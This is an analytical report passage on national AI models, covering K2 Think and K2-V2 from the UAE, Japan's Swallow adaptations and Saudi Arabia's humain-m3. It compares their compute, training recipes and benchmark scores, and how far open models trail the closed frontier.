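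## K2 Think: the Emirati model built on Qwen and then on its own base

Like Cursor, a government-backed team in the United Arab Emirates started with a borrowed base and then trained its own. It made the change in under five months, chiefly to control and document every stage of its model. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2 Think in September 2025 with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that supplied the computing power. They had built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Its successor of January 2026, K2 Think V2, starts from K2-V2, a 70B model that MBZUAI pretrained itself. (Neither has anything to do with Moonshot's Kimi K2.)

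### From Qwen to K2 Think

In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) say they chose Qwen2.5-32B because its size allows quick experiments and because Alibaba hadn't tuned it for reasoning, so any gain would come from their own recipe. They also wanted to learn how best to extend MBZUAI's own models. The university had already pretrained a 65B model in 2024.

The finished system has four parts:

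1. Supervised fine-tuning. The team trained Qwen on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public dataset of long worked reasoning in mathematics, programming, science and general conversation.
2. Reinforcement learning. It then ran GRPO on about 92,000 checkable problems from a collection called Guru, which covers mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables.
3. Planning. When a user asks a question, a separate language model picks out the key concepts and writes a short plan without solving the problem. K2 Think receives the plan along with the question.
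4. Selection. K2 Think writes three answers. Another language model compares them in pairs and discards the worse one each time.

Only the first two parts change the model. The other two take extra compute every time somebody uses it.

The table shows how the scores rose. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and Omni-HARD contains the 173 hardest olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. All figures are percentages.

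| Stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 79.3 | 72.1 | – | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 |
| With a plan only | 85.2 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 |
| With the best of three only | 90.8 | 81.2 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| With both | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and most of fine-tuning's benefit in mathematics came within the first half-pass through the data. In a separate test, the same reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of the Qwen base, without fine-tuning, by nearly 40 points, but raised the fine-tuned model's score by only 5. The base still finished far behind the fine-tuned model, as it had in DeepSeek's test at 32B.

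Planning was the least reliable part of the system. It lowered the AIME 2024 score slightly when used alone, and it did not improve the AIME 2025 score when the system was already choosing among three answers. But it shortened the answers by 2 to 12%.

The team tried to save compute by limiting answers to 16,000 tokens at first and raising the limit to 32,000 later, but the model never regained the score it had before reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the lower limit disrupted the way of reasoning the model had learned from fine-tuning examples of up to 32,000 tokens. They also report that the model improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but improved at logic and simulation only when the training included them. They attribute this to the base model's pretraining data, which contained much less logic and simulation.

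The technical report does not give GPU-hours. The project's lead has reportedly said that the final run used 200 to 300 chips and that development used several thousand. A month-long final run on 300 chips would have taken 216,000 GPU-hours, or 30% of what the yardstick cluster provides in a month. However, using several thousand chips for development would be well beyond the capacity of a modest national cluster.

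### The claim to beat models 20 times larger

MBZUAI (2025) announced at the launch that K2 Think outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times its size and led all open-source models in mathematics. The larger models must be DeepSeek's, which have 671 billion parameters. The claim is based on a composite score, the share of all problems solved across the four mathematics tests.

Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab soon published a critique objecting that test problems had leaked into the training data, that the comparisons with other models were unequal, and that K2 Think had used outside models to help produce its answers. The lab had designed its own benchmark, MathArena, to avoid contaminated tests (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025). After retesting K2 Think on it, the researchers concluded that the model's makers had overstated its performance.

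MBZUAI's own figures are detailed enough to check much of this. In the table below, the composite for K2 Think without help uses the same weighting on its scores after reinforcement learning. The last column averages the two AIME tests and HMMT and leaves out Omni-HARD.

| Model | Composite | Three contests only |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| K2 Think, without help | 63.6 | 76.8 |
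| Nemotron 32B (Nvidia) | 65.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67.2 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 55.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 80.2 | 92.9 |

The objection about outside help is correct and affects the ranking. In the full system, one outside model wrote a plan for K2 Think and another judged its answers, while its rivals gave single answers. Without that help, K2 Think falls behind DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 32B. Nemotron, which Nvidia built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model of the same family and size as K2 Think's base, beat the unaided K2 Think on all four tests.

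Contamination is harder to judge from outside, but the composite score is very sensitive to it because Omni-HARD supplies 173 of the 263 problems, or 66%. Its source, Omni-MATH, has been public since 2024, and other teams have trained on it. Without Omni-HARD, even the full system trails DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B by three to four points. When MBZUAI later revised Guru for V2, it listed removing test problems as an improvement, which suggests that the earlier version contained some. Qwen2.5 had probably also memorized some older contest problems before MBZUAI trained it.

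Some of the rivals' scores look low too. Cheng and colleagues give Qwen3-235B 75.4% on AIME 2025 and 61.9% on HMMT. Three months later, the same institute published 88.8% and 84.2% for a model with the same name, though it may have tested a newer version. The programming comparison also contains a mistake. The paper says that K2 Think's 64.0% on LiveCodeBench far exceeded the 42.2% of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, but the accompanying table lists 42.2% for a Qwen model and 73.2% for GPT-OSS 20B.

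The "twenty times larger" comparison is also a poor guide to how much compute the models use. DeepSeek V3.1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, only slightly more than K2 Think's 32 billion. On Omni-HARD, K2 Think's answers averaged 30,000 tokens and V3.1's averaged 25,000. K2 Think wrote three answers to each problem, so it used about three times as much compute as V3.1, not counting the planner and the judge.

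MBZUAI doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply. In July 2026, LLM360's model card, *K2 Think*, still referred readers to the original technical report for the model's results.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that K2 Think did better than the original R1 in contest mathematics, even without help and even against the higher R1 scores that DeepSeek reported. Within eight months, a 32B model had thus overtaken the much larger model that started the argument for low-compute post-training. But K2 Think wasn't the best open model in mathematics or near the frontier on broad tests. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 10.0%, while GPT-5, released a month earlier, scored 28.6%.

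### Why the team left Qwen

*K2-V2* (Liu, Tang et al., 2025) gives mainly scientific and practical reasons for making a new base model. Without the training data, nobody can trace a model's strengths and weaknesses to their source. Published results on reinforcement learning often disagree, and the team thinks hidden differences in pretraining data are a likely cause. The dispute over random rewards on Qwen is a good example of this problem.

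Their practical reason is that a developer who trains a model on new material needs to mix in some of the old data, and has to guess what that data was if someone else built the base. MBZUAI published K2-V2's training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model, so other teams don't have to guess either.

There was also a political reason. In its launch announcement, MBZUAI (2026) called V2 a major milestone for the country's technological sovereignty.

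### What a domestic base took

K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and the team pretrained it on 12.25 trillion tokens using Nvidia H200 chips. Pretraining took about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 12.25 trillion), compared with about 3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.

Mid-training followed in four stages totalling 2.7 trillion tokens. The team raised the context length from 8,000 tokens to 512,000 and added large amounts of written-out reasoning. It then fine-tuned the model with three passes over 17.4 billion tokens. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes about 250 steps of GRPO with a batch size of 256. The estimate below assumes 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems, all at the maximum length, so it is probably too high.

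| Stage | FLOP | Time on the yardstick cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Mid-training | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 33 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.2 × 10²² | 15 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | up to 2.3 × 10²² | under 3 days |

(The times assume 40% utilization, except for reinforcement learning, where they assume 10%.)

V2's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 1% as much compute as its pretraining, compared with about 5% for R1, measured in GPU-hours. But this comparison makes V2's post-training look more efficient than it was, because mid-training, which took 22% as much compute as pretraining, had already taught the model much of what it needed. A team starting from a base without that mid-training would have needed more post-training.

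At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining and mid-training would cost about $8.7 million and occupy the yardstick cluster for six months. As with V3, a modest cluster could supply the chip time, but a newcomer would lack MBZUAI's earlier model of nearly the same size, its cleaned web collection of 3.5 trillion words, and its tools for detecting a failing run and restarting it from the last good checkpoint. Even with these advantages, the team had to abandon and repeat parts of the run, mostly in the first 40% of pretraining.

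### How sovereign the model is

MBZUAI calls V2 fully sovereign and says that it used only data curated by its own Institute of Foundation Models. "Curated" is accurate, but models from abroad wrote much of that data:

- For pretraining, France's Mistral 7B wrote questions and answers about web pages, about 950 billion words including the pages themselves.
- For mid-training, the team collected more than 250 million mathematics problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solve them. It added an Nvidia dataset whose solutions came from DeepSeek-R1.
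- For fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers. The team had to filter out reasoning in which that model referred to itself as ChatGPT.

The university no longer depended on a foreign base model, but it still depended on foreign teacher models. If each of the 250 million solutions ran to 4,000 tokens, generating one set of them with Qwen3-32B would take about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than V2's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. The dependence is weaker than before, because all of these teachers have open weights and MBZUAI keeps the data even if their makers stop releasing models. Training from scratch, which South Korea requires in its national programme, doesn't by itself prevent reliance on foreign teachers.

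### From the base to V2

The scores below come from IFM's *K2 Think V2* and from *K2-V2-Instruct*, the model card published by LLM360, the university's open-model project. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and MMLU-Arabic does the same in Arabic.

| Test (%) | Pretrained | Mid 1 | Mid 2 | Mid 3 | Mid 4 | Fine-tuned | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 46.9 | 80.2 | 90.4 |
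| GPQA Diamond | 26.3 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 43.9 | 55.1 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| IF-Eval | 17.4 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 34.5 | 26.7 | 90.0 | – |
| MMLU | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 | – | – |
| MMLU-Arabic | 65.4 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 66.6 | 65.5 | – | – |

K2-V2 solved no AIME 2025 problems before mid-training, but by the end of it solved more than 80% of them within 64 attempts. The base had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematics from the web, yet it couldn't do contest problems until it was trained on reasoning from stronger models. Distillation had the same advantage over reinforcement learning in the pass@k experiments, and here it appears in a 70B model. Some of the rise may be superficial, however. Liu and colleagues noticed that certain scores jumped at the start of a stage and then stayed flat, which they interpret as a change in output style instead of new knowledge.

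General knowledge barely changed in English or Arabic. Reinforcement learning then added 10 points on AIME 2025 and 13 on HMMT, but fewer than four on GPQA. This time the team removed the test problems from Guru, so the gains are more credible than the first version's. It also limited answers to 32,000 tokens for the first 200 steps and raised the limit to 64,000 for the last 50, instead of starting below the length that had worked before.

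The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis evaluated V2 for its release in January 2026. By MBZUAI's account, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the firm's general index by four points over K2-V2. Its hallucination rate, roughly how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit it doesn't know, fell from 89% to 52%. Its score for reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. These gains matter more to ordinary users than contest mathematics does, though a model that still answers wrongly in about half the cases where it should admit ignorance needs careful supervision. MBZUAI says V2 isn't yet tuned to use tools, so it would be a poor choice for the long tasks on which companies with closed models were by then competing.

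### What the university gained and lost

The figures in this table come from several developers' tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Test (%) | K2 Think | K2 Think V2 | INTELLECT-3 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.2 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 73.8 | 84.8 | – | 84.2 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
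| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0 | 9.5 | 14.6 | – | 28.6 |

V2 is much better at mathematics than the first K2 Think, and it needs no planner or judge. But it also has more than twice as many parameters and better teachers, so the change of base doesn't explain all of the improvement. V2 came near the frontier only in mathematics. It barely improved in science and on hard general questions, trailing GPT-5, which had come out five months earlier, by 13 points on GPQA and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam.

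INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect built on Z.ai's base, suggests what the university could have achieved by continuing to use borrowed bases. It came out a little earlier than V2 and did about as well, with roughly a sixth of the compute that K2-V2's pretraining and mid-training would take on the yardstick cluster. It has 12 billion active parameters to V2's 70 billion, so it costs far less to run. In LLM360's own tests, GLM-4.5-Air, which anyone could download, beat the fine-tuned K2-V2 by one point on AIME 2025 and six on GPQA. A government interested only in scores would have done better to keep borrowing, but the UAE also got a model whose training its researchers can inspect and repeat, and the experience of making one.

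The UAE didn't get a better base model for Arabic, its official language. MBZUAI designed K2-V2's tokenizer for English and Arabic and gathered 203 billion words of Arabic text, but these made up only about 2% of the pretraining mix. K2-V2 scored 65.5% on MMLU-Arabic at the end of mid-training, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than a year older, scored 74.1%.

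## Swallow and humain-m3: adapting open models to Japanese and Arabic

K2-V2 took MBZUAI the equivalent of six months on the yardstick cluster and still scored lower in Arabic than an older Qwen model. A government that mainly wants a model for its own language can use less compute by continuing the pretraining of a strong open model on text in that language. Swallow, from Japan, and humain-m3, from Saudi Arabia, were both made this way. Swallow's developers did the training themselves on public supercomputers. A state-owned company commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax, the Chinese company that had made the starting model.

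### A university team on a public cluster

Two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo develop Swallow with AIST, a national research institute. Of the cases here, Swallow comes closest to what the low-compute argument describes. ABCI's project summary, *最先端AIモデルの研究開発*, lists the newest Swallow models among the results of a 2025 support programme on ABCI 3.0, AIST's public supercomputer. According to Okazaki's slides on how the team builds reasoning models, *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, ABCI 3.0 has 766 nodes with eight Nvidia H200s each, or 6,128 chips.

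The yardstick cluster would be about a sixth of that. The team also used its university's TSUBAME 4.0, which has 960 H100s, nearly as many as the yardstick cluster. ABCI's standard price is 3,300 yen per node-hour, or about $2.75 per chip-hour at 150 yen to the dollar.

Since December 2023, the team has adapted Llama 2, Mistral, several Llama 3 models and Gemma 2, followed in February 2026 by Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. This record supports the premise that a country can repeat the adaptation when a better base model comes out. The team can reuse the cleaned Japanese text with each new base, but it has to repeat the training.

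### What went into the models

The team adapted GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B and Qwen3 at 8B, 30B and 32B, using continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on each model. It started from post-trained versions of GPT-OSS because OpenAI released no pure base. The GPT-OSS models received 419.4 billion tokens of continued pretraining, according to the model card (Swallow LLM, *GPT-OSS-Swallow*, 2026), and the Qwen3 models received 200 billion (Swallow LLM, *Qwen3 Swallow*, 2026).

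| Text | Share | Tokens for GPT-OSS | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese web pages | 45% | 189 billion | Knowledge of Japan |
| English web pages | 20% | 84 billion | Preserving English |
| Mathematics and code | 20% | 84 billion | Preserving or improving these skills |
| Requests with reasoned answers | 15% | 63 billion | Preserving reasoning |

Good Japanese text is limited. The team started with 11.6 billion web pages and removed other languages, duplicates and low-quality pages, which left 69 million pages with 187 billion characters. A Japanese token covers at least one character on average, so 189 billion tokens would use up the whole collection and probably repeat some of it. Most languages have less text on the web than Japanese, so their text would run out sooner.

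### How new text can undo reasoning

GPT-OSS and Qwen3-32B could already reason at length before the team started. Okazaki reports that plain continued pretraining turned such models back into non-reasoning ones and sharply lowered their scores. This is probably because web pages rarely show long trial and error before an answer, so training on them with next-token prediction makes a model less likely to write that way.

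To remedy this, the team included requests with reasoned answers in the continued pretraining. It took everyday requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and mathematics, science and programming problems from an Nvidia dataset. It translated many of them into Japanese and had GPT-OSS-120B write its reasoning and an answer for each. The reasoning was in English even for the Japanese questions.

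When the team held these examples back until fine-tuning, the models repeated the same thought endlessly and never gave an answer on 10 to 40% of AIME problems. When the team instead mixed the examples into continued pretraining, these failures became rarer as training went on, and the models stayed stable after fine-tuning.

Ordinary Japanese chat data caused a similar loss. Okazaki reports the team's results from fine-tuning one model on two sets of examples. MATH-100 consists of 100 competition problems, here in Japanese. All figures are percentages.

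| Fine-tuning data | GPQA, Japanese | MATH-100, Japanese | AIME, English | LiveCodeBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75.8 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| English science, mathematics and code, with reasoning | 42.6 | 85.9 | 37.9 | 29.6 |
| The same, plus Japanese chat without reasoning | 37.3 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 37.7 |

English examples alone improved the model's reasoning on Japanese questions. Adding Japanese conversations that contained no reasoning pushed the Japanese mathematics score below its starting level, while the English scores kept rising. The model had learned to skip its reasoning when a question came in Japanese. An early version of Qwen3 Swallow had the same fault, and the team never released it. A country with chat examples from before reasoning models would need to add reasoning to them or leave them out.

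The makers of another Japanese model, QwQ Bakeneko, recovered the reasoning by arithmetic on the parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 billion more tokens and then used

new model = Japanese model + (QwQ-32B − Qwen2.5-32B)

with the sum done separately for every parameter. The part in brackets, known as a chat vector, transfers what Alibaba had trained into its reasoning model QwQ. In Swallow LLM's tests, the result had no obvious weaknesses and did well on questions about Japan. The step takes almost no compute, but it needs a reasoning model from the same family.

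### What the text added and what reinforcement learning added

Okazaki found that supervised fine-tuning added little, because its 1.1 million examples were of a kind already in the pretraining mix. For reinforcement learning, the team ran GRPO only on mathematics problems and rewarded only a correct final answer.

The team removed the penalty for drift and added routing replay, a fix for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, the program that generates rollouts and the program that updates the parameters can send the same token to different sub-networks. Mismatches between the two programs also lowered scores in Khatri and colleagues' tests and could make Prime Intellect's runs collapse. Routing replay makes the updating program reuse the generating program's choices of sub-network.

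The results below come from Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) and its counterpart for Qwen3. JamC-QA is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Japan. "The original" means OpenAI's or Alibaba's own finished model.

| Swallow model | Japanese average (%) | English average (%) | JamC-QA, points against the original | English tests against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 60.6 | 78.8 | +13.0 | Mixed |
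| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.2 | 80.4 | +11.4 | Mixed |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.7 | 69.4 | +4.6 | Average no higher |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1 | 73.2 | +3.6 | Average lower |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.9 | 79.2 | +3.9 | Higher on many |

The 8B Qwen3 model shows the effect of each stage most clearly because it began as a pure base model. Continued pretraining raised almost every score, including AIME and LiveCodeBench. JamC-QA and translation scores hardly changed after that, so the knowledge of Japan came from the added text, not from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning mainly improved scores on exam questions, science and mathematics. Reinforcement learning then raised scores on AIME, LiveCodeBench and the Japanese version of GPQA, although it used only mathematics problems.

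Okazaki also compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but its lead shrank with more attempts. He concludes that reinforcement learning makes correct answers easier to produce but doesn't enable the model to solve problems it couldn't already solve. This agrees with most of the pass@k evidence.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, Swallow's GPT-OSS models scored higher than OpenAI's originals by 23.3 points at 20B and 15.0 at 120B. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the 20B model was also trained on reasoning from the larger model, a form of distillation. The comparison may also overstate the gains, because the team ran the originals at their medium reasoning setting, while reinforcement learning had trained Swallow's models to reason for longer. The originals might have closed some of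 the gap at a higher setting.

The 120B model also lost 8.6 points on the English GPQA. The team hasn't found the cause, but suspects that its way of sampling answers contributed.

### Better at Japanese, but no nearer the frontier

Outside tests confirm that the added text improves knowledge of Japan. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that the 30B Qwen3 Swallow, after continued pretraining alone, scored higher than the original base model on five of seven Japanese tests, with a gain of 6.3 points on JamC-QA. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) finds that all but one of several Japanese adaptations of open models improved on Japanese cultural tests.

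Other skills can suffer. *JOR-Bench* (2026) covers operations research, in which a model might have to turn a description of a delivery problem into equations that software can solve. On average, Swallow scored below the untouched Qwen3 at both sizes tested:

| Size | Gap in English (points) | Gap in Japanese (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | −18.7 | −23.5 |
| 32B | −13.7 | −7.4 |

The 32B Swallow model beat Qwen3 by 25.6 points on one difficult set of problems in Japanese, so the extra training didn't hurt performance on every task. Still, a ministry that needed help with planning or logistics might have been better served by the original Qwen3, even when asking in Japanese.

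Swallow is well behind the frontier by its team's own comparisons. The team considers GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, to be the commercial model of comparable performance. The 120B Swallow model scored 91.6% on a Japanese conversation test, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 90.6% and GPT-5.1 Thinking at 89.7%, but the team warns that the test can hardly distinguish between the best models any more.

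According to the Swallow LLM model card, the team also didn't train the models to use tools, didn't test them on long documents and hasn't tuned them for safety. Those are serious gaps for public services, and tool use is a large part of what the leading closed models now offer. The team's 8B model still matched or beat Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same base on every Japanese test except one of general knowledge. As with INTELLECT-3, an outside team got better results than the base model's developer in the area it focused on.

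### Making a model reason in Japanese

Swallow's models answer in Japanese but often reason in English. Users and officials who want to follow the reasoning would prefer it in Japanese, and a model that reasons in Japanese would plausibly handle Japanese customs better. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) tested this in July on the 8B Qwen3 Swallow.

Jinnai, of the Japanese internet company CyberAgent, first fine-tuned the model on reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had translated into Japanese. Jinnai then ran GRPO with partial rewards for the right format, reasoning in Japanese and a correct answer, followed by a final round with a stricter reward. Without the initial fine-tuning, an average of 58% of batches provided no training signal for GRPO.

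The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, used Japanese in its reasoning on every problem, even those written in English. The same approach failed on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, where only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. Reinforcement learning required a model that already used Japanese in its reasoning often enough to be rewarded for it, and Swallow's continued pretraining had produced one.

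Jinnai then gave the models three tests of social and cultural judgement. The first uses everyday moral situations from Japan, the second uses situations written by English speakers and translated into Japanese, and the third, Jubaku, tests for cultural bias. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Swallow 8B | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese morality | 70.8 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Translated morality | 72.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
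| Jubaku | 92.9 | 97.9 | 85.8 |

Swallow scored 17.5 points higher than Qwen3 on the Japanese situations but only 3 points higher on the translated ones, which suggests that its training taught it something specific to Japan. Reasoning in Japanese brought no further benefit, and CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow on all three. Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics, code and logic made the model lose some of its social judgement. If so, adding cultural examples to the training might restore it.

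CAT-Thinking stayed competitive on most English mathematics and coding tests, but fell behind on mathematics and science questions in Japanese. The real gap may be larger, because Jinnai limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, which suited CAT-Thinking's short reasoning and may have cut off the longer reasoning of the other models. The training also led the model to begin, in 85% of cases, with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, probably because the reward required at least ten tokens of reasoning and this was an easy way to produce them.

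### humain-m3: a commission from Riyadh

In August 2025, HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, released ALLaM 34B, an Arabic model it had trained from scratch with more than 120 specialists. A year later it moved to a foreign base model, the reverse of the UAE's move. HUMAIN announced on 3 September 2026 that it had commissioned humain-m3 and that MiniMax had delivered it after further pretraining on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic text (HUMAIN, 2026). The model belongs to the MiniMax-M3 line and is the same size that MiniMax reports for M3, about 428 billion parameters with 23 billion active.

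Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on national models with Chinese bases, reports that HUMAIN's side first presented humain-m3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that its specifications matched M3's, and Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the claim, then acknowledged that it was built on M3.

Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, faced a similar embarrassment in March, when it released Rakuten AI 3.0 under a government-backed programme as Japan's largest high-performance model. Within hours, developers found the label "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file. Rakuten had also replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence with its own Apache licence, and added a notice crediting DeepSeek only after complaints. Singapore was more open about SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Its national AI programme switched the base from Llama to Qwen3-32B and, by Alibaba's account,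 trained it on more than 100 billion tokens in the region's languages. Huxiu says it then ranked first among open models on a regional leaderboard.

### What is known about humain-m3's quality

HUMAIN reports that humain-m3 had the highest average score among the frontier models it tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) introduced a public Stanford leaderboard that uses the same seven benchmarks. They include ArabicMMLU, whose questions come from school exams, and AlGhafa, a multiple-choice test that draws on public language datasets.

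A high average on such tests is good evidence that the model understands Arabic and has broad school-level knowledge, but weak evidence of how well it handles long tasks, research or programming, so it can't establish that humain-m3 is broadly near-frontier. The questions were also public before the model came out, and a trillion tokens of Arabic text could easily contain some of them.

No independent group appears to have published an evaluation of humain-m3. The most useful one would compare it with the untouched MiniMax-M3 on the same tests, since M3 may already have been strong in Arabic. It should include reasoning and coding, because Swallow's experience shows that training on a large amount of new text can damage both. Newer tests would also help. Gulf News' *UAE launches Jais 3, Arabic-native AI for speech, writing and agents* reports that in October MBZUAI and its partner Inception42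 released 24 benchmarks they had audited, along with Jais 3, a family of Arabic models.

Outsiders could run such tests more easily if they had the weights. HUMAIN planned to release them in October, after safety training, and meanwhile offered the model as a preview on its own platform. There appears to be no public report of their release. In November, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. The Arab News report did not identify that model's developer or include an update on humain-m3's weights.

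### Compute for the added text

The rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens gives an estimate for each round of continued pretraining. The times assume 40% utilization.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on the yardstick cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 5.1 billion | 419 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 hours |
| SEA-LION on Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 13 hours |
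| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 32 billion | 200 billion | 3.8 × 10²² | 27 hours |
| humain-m3 | 23 billion | 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 4 days |

The yardstick cluster provides about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Swallow 120B's continued pretraining would take little more than 1% of that, and humain-m3's about 14%. These are low estimates. Large mixture-of-experts models often use less of the chips' capacity, and at 10% utilization the runs would take four times as long. HUMAIN also counts only Arabic tokens, so if MiniMax mixed in as much other text as the Swallow team did, humain-m3's run would have taken about twice the compute. Neither estimate includes experiments, generating the synthetic answers or reinforcement learning. Even so, each run would fit within a month on a modest national cluster.

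Four days on the yardstick cluster would cost about $190,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the cost of chip time can hardly explain why HUMAIN left the training to MiniMax. MiniMax knew which older material to mix in with the Arabic, an advantage no outside team could buy with compute. It also kept the experience it gained from the work. The Swallow team had to guess what data its base models were trained on and spent effort on failures such as the unreleased first version of Qwen3 Swallow, but it can apply what it learned to the next open model.

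## The supply of open bases and their distance from the frontier

The Swallow team can adapt the next open model only if a company releases one, and the result also depends on how good that release is. Thomson Reuters's model scored about three points higher than its base on general tests, and INTELLECT-3 beat the base maker's own version by five. A country that builds on open models will therefore usually end up about as far behind the frontier as those models are.

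### How far behind, in months

Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months on average, against three months between 2023 and October 2025. It repeats one calculation for every day in the period:

1. Take the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index so far.
2. Go back through the models that held the overall record, and find the last date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model.
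3. Count the days since then.

To decide what is "significantly better", Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score. The open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous test. If it had to be ahead on the original results, the average lag would be six months.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By a strict count, that puts it about five months behind. But the uncertainty in each score is larger than the two-point gap between K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the two may count as equal under the looser test, which would shorten the lag.

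The average gap between open models and the frontier was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't release everything they have.

A lag in months also compares an open model with an older model, while a government choosing a model has to compare it with those on sale at the time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching GPT-5.4 from only 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

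The estimated lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the choice of formula. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1. Some of the gap on private benchmarks may come from the testing itself. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may not run them as well as the developers do.

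### The latest scores on one index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, with 60% of the weight on private test sets or withheld answers. Mistral's score in the table comes from Raschka's gallery of models, which copies the index's totals. The other scores are from the launch.

| Model | Weights | Index v5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58 |
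| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 26 |

The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on version 5. The new version also has harder tasks, so its private questions may not explain the whole change, but the wider gap fits the other evidence that public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

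On 27 October, Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best downloadable model was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* concluded that the gap had narrowed. The gap between the leader and the best downloadable model did fall, from 26 points to 12.

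The closed frontier then advanced again. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If that score is on version 5, as seems likely, K3.1 Pro was 19 points behind within weeks of its release.

### What an average hides

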